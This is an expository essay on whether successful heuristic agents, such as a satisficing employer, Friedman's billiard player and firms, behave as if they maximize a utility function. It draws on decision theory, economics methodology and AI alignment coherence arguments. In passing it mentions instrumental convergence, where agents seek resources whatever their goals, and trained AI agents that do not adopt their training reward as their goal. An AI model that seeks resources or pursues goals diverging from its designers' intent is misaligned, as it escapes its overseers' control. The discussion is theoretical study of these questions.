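# As-if optimization: must a successful heuristic agent behave like a utility maximizer?

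## Heuristics, maximizers and the question between them

As-if optimization is the idea, from economics and decision theory, that an agent may behave as though it had worked out the best available option even when it hasn't. An agent is anything that makes choices, such as a person, an animal, a firm or a computer program. People mostly use rules of thumb, while much of the theory of choice describes agents who always pick the best option. If successful rule-of-thumb agents choose as these ideal agents would, the theory covers them too. Economists, philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether they do.

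In *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, Osborne and Rubinstein (2023) describe an employer who interviews candidates in alphabetical order and hires the first one she considers good enough. If nobody is good enough, she hires the last person she interviewed. Suppose that four people apply, that she would score them Adams 70, Baker 85, Clark 95 and Davis 60, and that 80 is good enough. She interviews Adams, then interviews and hires Baker, without ever meeting Clark, the best of the four.

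Someone who maximized quality would have hired Clark, so in that sense the employer differs from a maximizer. But all her choices fit a single ranking of Baker, then Clark, then Davis, then Adams. If Baker withdraws, she hires Clark. If Clark withdraws too, she sees Adams and Davis, thinks neither is good enough, and hires Davis because she saw him last. Her hire from any other shortlist of these four also fits the ranking, and Osborne and Rubinstein prove that the hires of any employer who follows a rule like hers fit some ranking. An observer who saw only the shortlists and the hires could not tell her from someone who had the ranking in mind and always hired the highest-ranked candidate on the shortlist.

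Her rule is a *heuristic*, a choice rule that uses little information or computation and does not search for the best option. This one is *satisficing*, which means taking the first option that meets a set standard, the *aspiration level*. Her *choice function* records whom she would hire from each possible shortlist. (Four candidates make fifteen shortlists, counting those with one name.) A choice function is *rationalizable* if the agent always picks the best option under one fixed ranking. With three options there are 24 possible choice functions, and only six are rationalizable. For example, no ranking fits the choices of someone who picks *a* over *b*, *b* over *c* and *c* over *a*.

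### Preferences, utility and gambles

A ranking like this looks like a list of preferences, but *preference* has two uses. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers take a preference to be a judgment that one option is more desirable than another, and take that judgment to explain the choice. On the "revealed preference" view popular among economists, preferences merely represent choices or dispositions to choose. When only Adams and Davis apply, the employer hires Davis, so she prefers Davis in the economists' sense, though she presumably prefers Adams in the philosophers' sense, since she scored Adams ten points higher.

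A *utility function* assigns a number to each option, with higher numbers for the options the agent prefers. For the employer, the function could assign 4 to Baker, 3 to Clark, 2 to Davis and 1 to Adams. The numbers 100, 9, 8 and 0 would represent the same preferences, since only the order matters.

When outcomes are uncertain, the gaps between utilities matter as well as their order. Suppose a traveler likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, and we give Cardiff a utility of 1 and Amsterdam 0. To find Bangkok's utility, we offer her either Bangkok for certain or a lottery between the other two cities, and adjust the chance of Cardiff until she is indifferent. Suppose that chance is ¾. The lottery's *expected utility* is the average of the prizes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities, which is ¼ × 0 + ¾ × 1 = ¾. Bangkok's utility is therefore also ¾.

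This only works if the traveler's preferences over gambles satisfy four conditions, the *expected utility axioms*, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out in 1944.

- Completeness: given any two gambles, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. The traveler can compare Bangkok with a coin toss between Cardiff and Amsterdam.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C. Liking Cardiff over Bangkok and Bangkok over Amsterdam commits the traveler to liking Cardiff over Amsterdam.
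- Independence: mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, does not change which of them the agent prefers. If she prefers Cardiff to Bangkok, she prefers a coin toss between Cardiff and Amsterdam to a coin toss between Bangkok and Amsterdam.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B. For the traveler, a three-quarters chance of Cardiff does it. Someone who would not accept even the tiniest risk of Amsterdam would violate the axiom.

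*Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) presents the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem for mathematicians new to the subject. By this theorem, if an agent's preferences satisfy all four of these axioms, a utility function can assign numbers to outcomes so that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. These numbers are unique apart from the choice of zero and unit, as on a temperature scale.

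Of the axioms, completeness looks least like a requirement of reason. Many philosophers think a sensible person need not be able to compare a world in which two more people learn to read with one in which two more people reach the age of sixty. She may have a *preferential gap*, a lack of preference that remains even if one option is slightly improved. If she were indifferent, any small improvement would make her prefer the improved option. If "preference" just means choice, the question of whether she can compare the two worlds doesn't arise, because she has to pick something and whatever she picks counts as preferred.

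### Calculating a maximum and matching one

The claim that an agent calculates the best option is different from the claim that its behavior matches the best option under some ranking. Critics of "economic man" have mostly attacked the first claim. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon found a complete lack of evidence that people perform the computations of classical theory in choices of any complexity. He suggested that a person selling a house might instead set an acceptable price, say $15,000, and take the first offer that reaches it. The seller may have to accept or refuse each offer before the next arrives, and so may never get to choose between $16,000 and $25,000. Simon also tried a similar method on two chess positions. Looking ahead eight moves for each player gives about 10²⁴ legal continuations, but he had to examine fewer than 100 because he searched for clearly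 winning positions instead of valuing every position.

That is good evidence about calculation, but a defender of the maximizing model can accept all of it. Osborne and Rubinstein give the standard defense, that people rarely choose by consulting a ranking but often behave as if they did. Milton Friedman had earlier made the same argument about an expert billiard player, who shoots as if he knew the mathematics of the table. The theorem is likewise about preferences, not how anyone arrives at them.

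According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, economists in the 1940s shifted their attention from how people reason to what they choose, and Simon thought this left out the part that needed explaining. Whether he was right depends on what people mean when they say an agent behaves "as if" it maximizes utility. They use the phrase to make at least three claims about behavior, of very different strength.

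### Three as-if claims

The *weak as-if claim* is that some utility function fits the agent's behavior, over outcomes described as finely as we like. That freedom in describing outcomes makes the claim much weaker. Osborne and Rubinstein borrow an example from Luce and Raiffa in which a diner in a strange restaurant can have salmon at $2.50 or steak at $4.00, and orders the salmon. The waiter returns to say that there are also snails and frog's legs. The diner detests both, but switches to steak. No ranking of the four dishes fits his choices, because he picks salmon over steak from the first menu and steak over salmon from the second. But his switch makes sense, since a kitchen that serves snails can probably cook a good steak. A ranking does fit if we treat good steak and bad steak as different outcomes.

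That split is reasonable, but the weak claim also permits unreasonable ones. If outcomes are described as entire histories, we can assign a utility of 1 to every history in which the agent does what it would in fact do and 0 to the rest, and any behavior then maximizes utility. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature that just twitches. The weak claim is true of this creature and of every other agent, so we learn nothing about a particular agent from knowing that the claim is true of it.

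The *outcome as-if claim* is that a utility function fits over outcomes specified in advance, and this one can be false. *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, describes someone who pays $50 for a taxi from Berkeley to San Francisco, $50 to go on to San Jose, and $50 to get back to Berkeley, preferring each new city to the last. If the outcomes are cities and money, and more money is better, no utility function fits. One does fit if the outcomes are whole journeys, since this person may enjoy the round trip, but the outcome claim doesn't allow the outcomes to be redefined that way after the fact.

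The even stronger *stable as-if claim* is that one such function still fits when the environment changes, and so predicts new behavior.

The employer meets the weak claim, and also the outcome claim as long as the interviews stay alphabetical, but she fails the stable claim. If she sees the same people in reverse order, she rejects Davis and hires Clark. If only Adams and Davis apply, she sees Davis first and hires Adams. The ranking that fits her choices is now Clark, Baker, Adams, Davis. It has changed even though her scores, standard and rule have not. The new ranking matches the order of her scores, so an observer who saw only reverse-order interviews would mistake her for a perfect maximizer of quality.

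A defender of the as-if view could include the interview order in the outcomes, so that "Clark, seen second from the end of the alphabet" has its own utility. A single utility function would then fit her choices under both orders. But we could use it to predict her choice under a third order only if we already knew her rule, in which case we wouldn't need the function.

### Success and consistency

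The argument so far has been about consistency, but success needs its own measure. The *objective function* measures how well the agent has done. Here it might be the quality of the person hired, minus a penalty for the hours spent interviewing. The *revealed utility function* is the one an observer reconstructs from the agent's choices. In the alphabetical case, the objective function ranks Clark above Baker, and the revealed utility function reverses that order.

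Choices can be consistent and still be bad by the chooser's own scores. When only Adams and Davis apply and the employer interviews them alphabetically, she meets both and hires the worse one. If Adams is still available, this is a mistake by her own scores, yet her choices are consistent. In a starker example from Osborne and Rubinstein, a person who always picks whatever causes her the most pain is rational by their definition. Levine notes a related gap in machine learning. Engineers often train an AI agent by scoring its actions with a reward function, but the resulting agent need not adopt that reward as its own effective utility function, especially once it operates somewhere unlike its training.

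### The dispute

AI theorists posed several of their problems for ideal maximizers, including instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with different final goals to seek the same means, such as resources. One reply is that capable agents need not be ideal maximizers, since humans are capable and are not ideal maximizers. DragonGod (2023) makes this argument in *Contra "Strong Coherence"*, a pseudonymous essay that defines strong coherence as choosing actions to maximize the expected value of a single fixed utility function over states of the world. DragonGod argues that humans and other animals do not fit that description. Fear, play and friendship presumably spread because they helped our ancestors reproduce, but we care about them for themselves, and they influence our decisions more in some contexts than in others. If powerful AI systems turn out the same way, most work on ideal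 agents will be of no use for them. DragonGod labels all this "low confidence speculation".

The counter-reply is that a successful heuristic agent behaves like a maximizer, whatever goes on inside it. The main step comes from Arbital, where the taxi passenger ends up where she started, $150 poorer. She followed a *dominated strategy*, a course of action that is worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. If someone else had arranged the trades to profit from her, they would have been a *money pump*, a series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but together leave it worse off by its own standards. Because such losses are easy to spot, strong enough pressure to perform well should remove them, whether it comes from evolution, from training or from the agent noticing its losses. The conclusion of a *coherence argument* is then that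 an agent without dominated strategies must be representable as maximizing expected utility.

Arbital's version is more careful than that summary. Perfect consistency requires more computation than any real agent has, so the article claims only that humans won't be able to predict large inconsistencies in a highly optimized agent. It also allows that an inconsistency might survive if it does the agent no harm.

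To carry the old problems over to heuristic agents, the counter-reply needs all of the following.

1. Some agents that rely on heuristics succeed reliably, by a given objective function, across many environments.
2. An agent that succeeds reliably avoids dominated strategies, because the process that made it successful removes them.
3. An agent that avoids dominated strategies has preferences that satisfy the four expected utility axioms.
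4. An agent whose preferences satisfy the axioms behaves as if it maximized the expected value of some utility function.
5. That function is over outcomes that we can specify in advance.
6. The same function goes on fitting when the environment changes.
7. The problems posed for ideal maximizers depend on how those agents behave, and not on how they calculate.
8. Therefore those problems also arise for successful heuristic agents.

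Premise 4 is the theorem, and nobody disputes it. It takes the list of outcomes as given and concerns preferences at a single time, so it cannot establish premises 5 and 6. DragonGod accepts something close to premise 2, that avoiding dominated strategies shapes what people do, but holds that it acts on their shifting values without replacing them with one fixed ranking. So the two sides can agree that successful agents stop paying for circular taxi rides and still disagree about whether one utility function will predict where such an agent goes next.

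## Friedman's argument that successful agents can be treated as maximizers

The best-known argument that successful agents behave like maximizers comes from Friedman's *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953). It is shorter than the coherence argument because it infers an agent's behavior directly from its success, without dominated strategies or axioms. Friedman was replying to critics who had asked businessmen how they made decisions and been told about rules of thumb, such as pricing at average cost. He thought that testing economic theory this way was about as good as testing theories of longevity by asking eighty-year-olds why they had lived so long. In his view, we should judge a theory by whether it correctly predicts the phenomena it covers, not separately by whether its assumptions are realistic.

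### From a falling ball to a firm

In a vacuum, a body falls ½gt² feet in t seconds, where g is about 32. By this formula, a ball dropped from a 100-foot roof should land in 2.5 seconds. Air at street level presses on everything at about 15 pounds per square inch, but a compact ball still takes very nearly the time the formula gives. Friedman therefore describes the ball as falling as if it were in a vacuum. He means only that the air has a negligible effect on the time of the fall, not that the air is thin.

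The formula is wildly wrong for a feather, though the air pressure is the same. It also does badly for a ball dropped from 30,000 feet, even though the air is thinner there. The formula predicts that the ball will pass 20,000 feet after 25 seconds, moving at 800 feet per second, but a real ball takes noticeably longer. Friedman concludes that we have to try the formula and keep track of where it works, because we can't settle the matter by asking whether 15 pounds per square inch is close to zero. How much error we should accept depends on how well rival theories do and on how hard it would be to get the extra accuracy.

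Friedman next supposes that the leaves on a tree are arranged as if each one sought as much sunlight as it could get, knew the relevant physics and could move wherever it liked. We would then expect more leaves on the south side than on the north, but less of a difference, or none, on a northern slope or where something shades the south side. The hypothesis doesn't require leaves to know or seek anything, because they grow better in sunlight, which produces the same arrangement. Friedman admits that he doesn't know where the hypothesis stops working, though he expects the kind of tree and the soil to matter.

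Friedman's next example is an expert billiard player. To predict his shots, we assume that he can judge every angle exactly, work through the formulas instantly and send the ball in the best direction. The player doesn't actually make these calculations. Asked how he chooses a shot, he may say that he "just figures it out", and then rub a rabbit's foot to make sure. Friedman trusts the predictions anyway, because someone who couldn't somehow reach essentially the same result would not be an expert. He doesn't give a case where these predictions would fail, as he does with the feather in his example of falling bodies.

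Finally, Friedman argues that firms behave as if they knew all their costs and the demand for their products and maximized their expected returns. Such a firm expands production until the last unit costs as much to make as it brings in. Managers don't solve the equations, but Friedman argues, much as the economist Armen Alchian had, that a firm whose behavior was far from maximizing returns would probably not stay in business long. He puts even more weight on the countless times economists have used the hypothesis without contradiction, though he concedes that this record is very hard to document.

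Friedman's discussion of cigarette makers shows where an as-if claim about firms can fail. The claim is that they behave as if they were perfect competitors, selling identical products and each too small to affect the price. He expects this to give roughly the right answer about how a permanent tax increase will change the price of cigarettes. But it would have been a bad guide to how the firms responded to price controls in the Second World War. Their costs must have risen while the legal price stayed the same, so perfect competitors would have made fewer cigarettes. The actual firms made many more, presumably because each was anxious to protect its brand and market share.

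### Track record and expertise

These examples give two reasons for trusting a maximizing model. With the falling ball, the only reason is that the formula has worked for other compact balls dropped from roofs, so we expect it to work for the next one. The ball isn't good or bad at falling, so we can't infer anything from its success.

For the billiard player, by contrast, Friedman mentions no record of predicted shots and infers from the player's expertise that the predictions would be excellent. For firms he cites both a record of successful predictions and survival in business, which takes the place of expertise.

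A record of accurate predictions is a good reason to use a maximizing model in the kinds of cases the record covers. It would be an equally good reason to use a heuristic model if that model had predicted better. The argument from expertise, if it worked, would let us infer how a successful agent behaves before testing any predictions, but it also needs more support.

To treat a successful agent as a maximizer, we need a measure of success that doesn't depend on the model, such as games won. We also need to know what the agent is trying to do. A billiards hustler who loses on purpose to raise the stakes may be as skilled as any champion, but if we assume he is trying to win the current game, we will mispredict his most important shots. Finally, the expert's performance has to be close to the best possible. Garry Kasparov was an expert at chess because he beat other people, but much better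 play was still possible. He was the strongest human player in the world when he lost a match to the computer Deep Blue in 1997.

An agent can do nearly as well as a maximizer while behaving very differently. Suppose a billiard player often has a choice between two shots, one that he would make 92% of the time and one that he would make 90% of the time. If he always takes the 90% shot, he makes two fewer shots in every hundred and is still an expert. But a model that predicts he will take the best shot is wrong every time. The model is more reliable once he has picked a ball and a pocket, because then only a narrow range of directions will work. So we can infer the most about an agent's behavior from its success when nearly everything else it could have done would have failed.

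### What "expert" means

The argument from expertise may also be circular. If an expert is someone who plays almost optimally, then experts do so by definition, but we can't call anyone an expert until we have compared his play with the optimum. If an expert is someone who wins tournaments, we can identify experts easily, but it no longer follows that they play almost optimally. Friedman's remark about billiard players is persuasive partly because it is easy to confuse the two meanings.

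Friedman can avoid this problem because he requires a theory's predictions to be "not truistic", meaning that they must be able to fail. We could test the model by taking the players who won most often last season, calculating the best direction for each shot they attempt this season, and comparing it with the direction they choose. If the model passed, though, we would trust it because of its track record. The players' expertise would only have given us a reason to try it.

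This test is much harder to run on a firm. Simon's *Testability and Approximation* (2007), a comment for a 1962 American Economic Association session on Friedman's methodology, pointed out that nobody had observed whether firms are at their profit-maximizing positions. Simon couldn't imagine how anyone would, since an economist is no better placed than the firm to discover the best position. For the same reason, we can't check whether the firms that survive are the ones that maximize.

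An economist can still test how behavior changes, for example whether people buy less of something when its price rises, as they generally do. But Simon (1978), in his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, argued that such findings can't distinguish maximizers from other agents. He quoted Gary Becker, an economist on the other side of the dispute, who had shown that many decision rules produce this pattern, including irrational ones. If a shopper spends a random share of her $60 on apples, and the share averages half, she will buy an average of 30 apples when they cost $1 each and 15 when they cost $2. Her demand falls as the price rises even though she isn't maximizing anything.

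Simon believed that every finding in the aggregate data could be explained without a theory of maximizing, although he said a much longer review would be needed to establish this. Some findings looked worse for the maximizing theory than for its rivals. For example, competition is stable under the theory only if a firm's costs per unit start rising once it gets big enough, but in many industries, costs at the largest scales were flat or still falling.

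### Success at one task and consistency across tasks

Even if the argument from expertise works for billiards, it shows only that the player's shots fit one objective, winning the game. It doesn't show that his other choices fit any objective. Suppose tournaments in Leeds, York and Hull fall on the same weekend, and he would win whichever he entered. When he is offered two at a time, he picks Leeds over York, York over Hull and Hull over Leeds. No ranking of the tournaments fits these choices, even though he would play flawlessly at all three.

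A defender could extend the argument to careers, since a career is a task too and a player who chooses his tournaments badly may do worse over the years. We would then need a measure of success for whole careers and evidence that the player comes close to the best possible career, and his skill at the table doesn't show that he does.

Friedman was cautious about this sort of transfer. He thought that if a hypothesis works for one purpose, we should be somewhat more confident that it will work for another, but that it is hard to say how much more, because that depends on how closely related the purposes are. He also saw nothing inconsistent in treating the same firm as a perfect competitor for one problem and a monopolist for another, just as the same chalk mark can stand for a line when we draw a graph and a surface when we color a map.

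Choosing a model to suit each problem is sensible, but it does little to show that a successful agent has a single utility function. An economist who switches models from one problem to the next isn't relying on the stable as-if claim.

### Where the prediction stops

Friedman's best reply to counterexamples is that a specification of the circumstances in which a hypothesis works is "an essential part of the hypothesis". So a feather doesn't refute the law of falling bodies, because the law, properly stated, doesn't cover feathers. *In defense of unrealistic assumptions* offers sociologists a similar defense, suggesting that critics mistake a theory's assumptions for its scope conditions, the circumstances in which it is supposed to apply.

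This is a good reply as long as we settle the range before the test. If we can shrink it after every failure, no failure will ever count against the hypothesis. For falling bodies, a more general theory that accounts for air resistance helps us do this. For the cigarette makers, Friedman says economists would doubtless have recognized the wartime exception beforehand. But they would have needed to know that the firms cared about their brands and market shares, and so something about how the firms made decisions.

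Simon had a related complaint about the physics. He accepted ignoring the air when it makes little difference, but the assumption of a vacuum is then close enough to the truth that the formula's success doesn't justify assumptions that are far from it. Under his "principle of continuity of approximation", conclusions drawn from ideal conditions will be approximately right if real conditions are close enough to the ideal ones. In his Nobel lecture, Simon added that we can't use the vacuum formula to predict how a heavy body sinks in molasses.

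The formula requires drag to be small compared with the object's weight. This is true of a ball dropped from a roof, but not of a feather, or of a ball dropped from 30,000 feet once it has picked up speed, because drag increases with speed. The ball dropped from 30,000 feet therefore only looks like a counterexample to Simon's principle, even though the air up there is closer to a vacuum and the formula does worse. Mäki, in *Unrealistic assumptions and unnecessary confusions*, recommends reading some of a theory's assumptions in this way, as claims that a particular factor is negligible. Predictive tests are then a way to find out whether it is.

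For an agent that uses a heuristic, the corresponding claim is that its choices differ negligibly from a maximizer's. It is hard to tell when that will be true without knowing the heuristic. An observer who had watched the employer make a hundred alphabetical hires could predict them very well from a ranking, yet have no warning that the ranking would change if she reversed the order of her interviews. Simon concluded more generally that choices depend on the particular heuristic as well as on the situation, so a theory that describes actual decisions has to include the process behind them.

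Simon also thought that the maximizing model had already failed for choices under uncertainty. He cited experiments by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, in which people in some circumstances gave far too little weight to what they already knew and in others far too much, and research by Howard Kunreuther and colleagues on who buys flood insurance. He said the evidence showed that people "do not even behave as if" they had done the calculations, so the model could not be defended by replying that nobody had ever claimed they did them.

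### As-if models in behavioral economics

Behavioral economists set out to make economics more realistic, but many still model people as maximizers with a different objective. Berg and Gigerenzer (2010) argue in *As-If Behavioral Economics* that these behavioral economists therefore rely on as-if models as heavily as the economists they criticize.

Their leading example is prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky developed to explain choices that expected utility theory gets wrong. If the theory is taken literally, a person adjusts every probability and payoff in a gamble, multiplies each adjusted payoff by its adjusted probability, and adds up the results. She does this for every gamble on offer and picks the one with the highest total. This is more work than calculating expected utility, and few people would call it a realistic account of how anyone chooses.

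Another example is David Laibson's model of impulsiveness, which adds one number to the standard model of saving and spending. This number reduces the weight a person gives to everything in the future. If she counts all future benefits at 70% of their value, and we ignore ordinary discounting, $12 tomorrow is worth $8.40 to her, so she will take $10 today instead. But she would rather have $12 in a year and a day than $10 in a year, since the reduction applies to both. The model captures this familiar kind of inconsistency, but it also assumes that she examines every possible plan for her future spending and picks the one with the highest score.

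Berg and Gigerenzer are also unimpressed by the evidence for such models. Adding an adjustable number to a model nearly always improves its fit to existing data, so a better fit doesn't show that the model will predict anything new. They find some of the explanations close to circular. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. When someone turns down $2 out of $10, economists can add a term to her utility function for how she feels about getting less than the other player. They then explain her refusal by that feeling, which they inferred from the refusal. Berg and Gigerenzer quote the economists Ken Binmore and Avner Shaked, who complained that the best-known model of this sort used different numbers for different data sets.

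Friedman should agree with much of this, since he wanted predictions about things nobody had yet observed. A utility function that economists refit to each new experiment can support the weak as-if claim, or at most the outcome claim, but not the stable one.

A footnote in Berg and Gigerenzer reports an observation by the economist Chris Starmer about Friedman and Leonard Savage, who used the billiard example together in 1948. According to Starmer, they held that economists need not judge a theory by whether it describes mental processes correctly, but they defended this position with an unstated model of mental processes. This could happen because, if we expect the player to reach the best result on a shot he has never faced, we must think that something in his head reliably produces such results.

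Berg and Gigerenzer instead want research into the rules that people actually use. Moscati (2023), in *Behavioural and heuristic models are as-if models too*, replies that existing heuristic models are also as-if models. One of his main examples is the priority heuristic, in which people compare gambles one feature at a time instead of weighing everything together. He argues that even this procedure is too demanding for real people to follow, consciously or unconsciously. He doesn't mean this as a criticism, because he thinks a decision model can have scientific value by accounting for people's choices or helping to guide policy, even if the mechanism it describes is a fiction.

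If Moscati is right, Berg and Gigerenzer can't claim that heuristic models are better because they alone describe what goes on in people's heads. But his defense doesn't favor maximizing models either. We can treat a successful agent as if it maximized utility or as if it followed a heuristic, and when the two models predict different choices, we can't tell from the agent's success which one to believe.

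### Two readings of Friedman

Most readers have taken Friedman to be an instrumentalist, someone who thinks that theories are tools for making predictions and that it doesn't matter whether they are true. In *Friedman's instrumentalism in F53. A Weberian reading*, Galbács (2019) traces this interpretation to Stanley Wong in 1973 and Lawrence Boland in 1979, and reports that Friedman approved of it. Galbács defends it by arguing that Friedman cut the connection between a model's assumptions and the real properties of the people it describes. Without that connection, a model can't explain what causes those people's behavior.

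Hoover (2004), in *Milton Friedman's Stance*, instead reads Friedman as a causal realist, someone who wants to discover the mechanisms that produce what we observe. His best evidence comes from Friedman's work with Anna Schwartz on money and business cycles. They imagined finding that the production of dressmakers' pins had risen and fallen ahead of the whole economy for ninety years. Even then, they said, nobody would adopt a pin theory of the business cycle. Pins are a trivial part of the economy, and it is hard to see how making more of them could cause a boom. Someone who cared only about successful predictions would have less reason to object to such a theory.

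Friedman's example of the leaves is weaker evidence. Hoover notes that Friedman preferred to explain their arrangement by how leaves grow, which is a mechanism. But Friedman said he preferred this explanation because it belongs to a more general theory that has survived more tests. He expressly denied that he preferred it for having more realistic assumptions.

Mäki thinks the essay is too inconsistent to support any single reading. Friedman treats unrealistic assumptions as harmless in some places and as a virtue in others. Mäki points out that if they were a virtue, we could improve on the theory of the firm by assuming that businessmen try to maximize their losses. He shows that a reader can select and correct passages to produce a realist version of the essay, and he acknowledges that this version matches his own views.

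How we read Friedman's argument affects how far we can extend a maximizing model of a successful agent. An instrumentalist relies on the model because it has predicted well, and so has little reason to rely on it in circumstances very different from those where it has been tested. A causal realist can extend it further, but only after finding out what makes the agent act like a maximizer and whether the same mechanism will operate in the new circumstances. In the employer's case, that means finding out her hiring rule.

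## When a heuristic's choices fit a utility function

The employer's rule of thumb produces choices that fit a ranking, because removing someone she would have turned down anyway never changes whom she hires. She hires Baker from the full list of four, and she still hires Baker if Davis withdraws. Some rules of thumb produce choices that fit no ranking. If she had switched to Clark when Davis withdrew, she would have picked Baker over Clark from one list and Clark over Baker from the other, and no ranking fits both choices.

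*Property α*, which economists also call the independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires that if an agent picks an option from a set, it also picks that option from every subset that contains it. Chernoff formulated the property in 1954.

### Why property α is enough

Osborne and Rubinstein prove that on a finite set of options, a choice function is rationalizable if and only if it has property α. A rationalizable choice function has the property because the best option in a set is also the best in any subset that contains it.

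For the other half, we build a ranking from the agent's own choices. We offer the agent every option and rank its choice first. We then remove that option, offer the rest, rank the new choice second, and repeat until no options are left. Now let *m* be the highest-ranked member of any set of options. When the agent picked *m* during the construction, every member of the set was still on offer, because we had removed only options ranked above *m*. The agent therefore picked *m* from a collection that contains the set, so by property α it also picks *m* from the set itself. Thus the agent always chooses the highest-ranked option in a set.

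With four options, this takes only three real choices if we already know that property α holds. To check that, we might have to see the agent choose from all eleven sets of two or more options.

Few choice functions satisfy property α. With three options, the agent has three ways to choose from the full set and two ways to choose from each of the three pairs, which gives 24 choice functions. Six of these are rationalizable, one for each possible ranking. With four options, 24 of 20,736 are rationalizable, and with five, 120 of about 310 billion. With four or more options, an agent that settled each choice by drawing lots would almost never produce a complete record that fits a ranking. A record that does fit is therefore evidence of a systematic process, though that process need not be a search for the best option.

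### The satisficing proof

Osborne and Rubinstein illustrate this with an agent that chooses among options *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, which it values at −1, −2, 1 and 3. The agent looks at them in alphabetical order and takes the first one worth at least 0. If none is, it takes the last one.

From the full set, the agent takes *c* without examining *d*. Without *c*, it takes *d*. When only *a* and *b* are left, neither is good enough, so it takes *b*. Its choices therefore fit the ranking *c*, *d*, *b*, *a*.

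The same construction works for any satisficer with a fixed search order and a fixed aspiration level. The ranking lists the satisfactory options first, in search order, and then the unsatisfactory ones in reverse search order. If a set contains a satisfactory option, the agent takes the first one it meets, which is the highest-ranked option in the set. If nothing in the set is satisfactory, the agent takes the last option it meets, which is again the highest-ranked because of the reversed order.

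This ranking puts *c* above *d* and *b* above *a*, though the agent values *d* more than *c* and *a* more than *b*. As with the employer, the revealed utility function differs from the agent's valuation. An observer who relied on it to help the agent might replace the agent's *d* with a *c*, leaving the agent worse off by 2.

We can also infer very little from the ranking about how the agent chooses. It fits an agent that searches in the order *c*, *d*, *b*, *a* and accepts anything; one that searches in the order *a*, *b*, *d*, *c*, accepts nothing, and so ends up with the last option; and a maximizer that actually prefers *c*. Any ranking could belong to a satisficer who looks at the options in that order and finds them all good enough. This is why Dean (2017), in *Search and Satisficing*, tells students that satisficing with a fixed search order makes the same predictions about choices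 as utility maximization.

The ranking differs from the agent's values partly because the agent follows an odd rule when nothing is good enough. In Dean's version, a car buyer who finds no satisfactory car goes back and buys the best one on the lot. An agent that did this with *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* would have the ranking *c*, *d*, *a*, *b*. Its choices among bad options would then match its values, but it would still choose *c* over *d*.

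### When the search order changes

When the employer reversed the order of her interviews, a different ranking fitted her choices. If the order varies from one choice to the next, there may be no ranking that fits them all. Suppose the agent searches all four options alphabetically and takes *c*. The next day only *c* and *d* are available, and it sees *d* first and takes it. Together, these two choices violate property α.

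Calling the agent a satisficer can be as empty as saying that it maximizes a utility function. If the order in which the agent sees the options can change from one choice to the next and we can't observe it, satisficing also fits any set of choices. As Dean points out, we can always suppose that every option was good enough and that the agent took whichever it saw first.

We can avoid this by recording the order of the options, as a shop can when its website lists products from top to bottom. Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, describe choices from such lists and represent a satisficer by a ranking with ties. All satisfactory options tie for first place, and the agent takes the earliest of them on the list. All unsatisfactory options tie for second, and if no option is satisfactory, the agent takes the last one on the list.

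So the utility function that assigns 1 to *c* and *d* and 0 to *a* and *b* still fits when the search order changes. By itself, it predicts only that the agent will take *c* or *d* whenever it can. To predict which, we also need the search order and the tie-breaking rule. If we allowed more ties, we could learn even less from the function. A function that assigns the same number to every option fits every possible choice, which is why Osborne and Rubinstein call a choice function rationalizable only if the agent's pick is always the *unique* best option.

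A fixed search order is not enough to make the choices fit a utility function if the aspiration level changes. Suppose the agent searches alphabetically but demands a value of at least 2 when it has four options and only 0 when it has two. It takes *d* from the full set but *c* from the pair *c* and *d*, so property α fails again.

People may well behave like this. Dean reports an experiment in which people chose among written-out sums, such as "four plus eight minus four", and each option was worth the answer to its sum. They could change their selection as often as they liked, and the experimenters recorded it at a random moment, so people had a reason to keep the best sum they had found so far selected. The experimenters estimated people's aspiration levels from the points at which they stopped looking. For short sums, the estimate was about 9.5 with 10 options, 11.2 with 20 and 15.5 with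 40.

*Order-k Rationality* (Barberà, de Clippel and colleagues, 2019) proposes a weaker kind of fit that allows for this. The agent must pick one of the top *k* available options under some ranking, not necessarily the best, and *k* may depend on the menu. Suppose *k* is 2 and there are four options. An agent that looks at any three and takes the best of them always gets one of the top two, because it leaves out only one option. So does a satisficer who accepts either of the top two, whatever order it searches in. We can't tell these two agents apart from their choices if we don't see the order of search, but the theory still excludes an agent if no single ranking puts all its choices in the top two. When *k* is 1, the agent must maximize, and as *k* grows the theory excludes fewer patterns of choice.

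### Heuristics that fit no ranking

Other heuristics violate property α even when the order of search and the standard stay fixed. Osborne and Rubinstein describe someone who orders political candidates from left to right and always chooses the middle one. From five candidates, she chooses the third. If the two leftmost candidates drop out, she chooses the fourth, which is now in the middle. No ranking can produce both choices, because it would have to put the third candidate above the fourth in the first case and below it in the second.

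Shortlisting can have the same effect. Rubinstein and Salant describe a person booking a resort who first strikes out any resort that has fewer stars and a higher price than another, and then chooses among the rest by some more complicated rule. Say she likes resort A more than B, B more than C, and C more than A, and that B has more stars than C and costs less. If only A and C are available, she books C. If B is also available, she strikes out C and books A, so adding B changes her choice even though she doesn't book B.

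Her choices between pairs also form a cycle, so no ranking of the three options fits them. Yet she follows the same two steps every time. Manzini and Mariotti (2004), in *Rationalizing Boundedly Rational Choice*, study agents who, like her, apply criteria in a fixed order, eliminating options until one remains. They argue that such agents are consistent in a sense that economists' usual definition doesn't cover.

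Manzini and Mariotti show that some choices don't fit any sequence of criteria, however long. One example is the diner who switches from salmon to steak when he hears about the snails, and who would also take salmon over snails. If he were applying criteria in sequence, the first one to separate salmon from steak would have to favor salmon, and so would the first to separate salmon from snails. With all three on the menu, steak and snails would therefore each be eliminated before any criterion could eliminate salmon in their favor. He would have to order salmon, but he orders steak. The same pattern arises for some people who choose the median, so their choices don't fit any sequence of criteria either.

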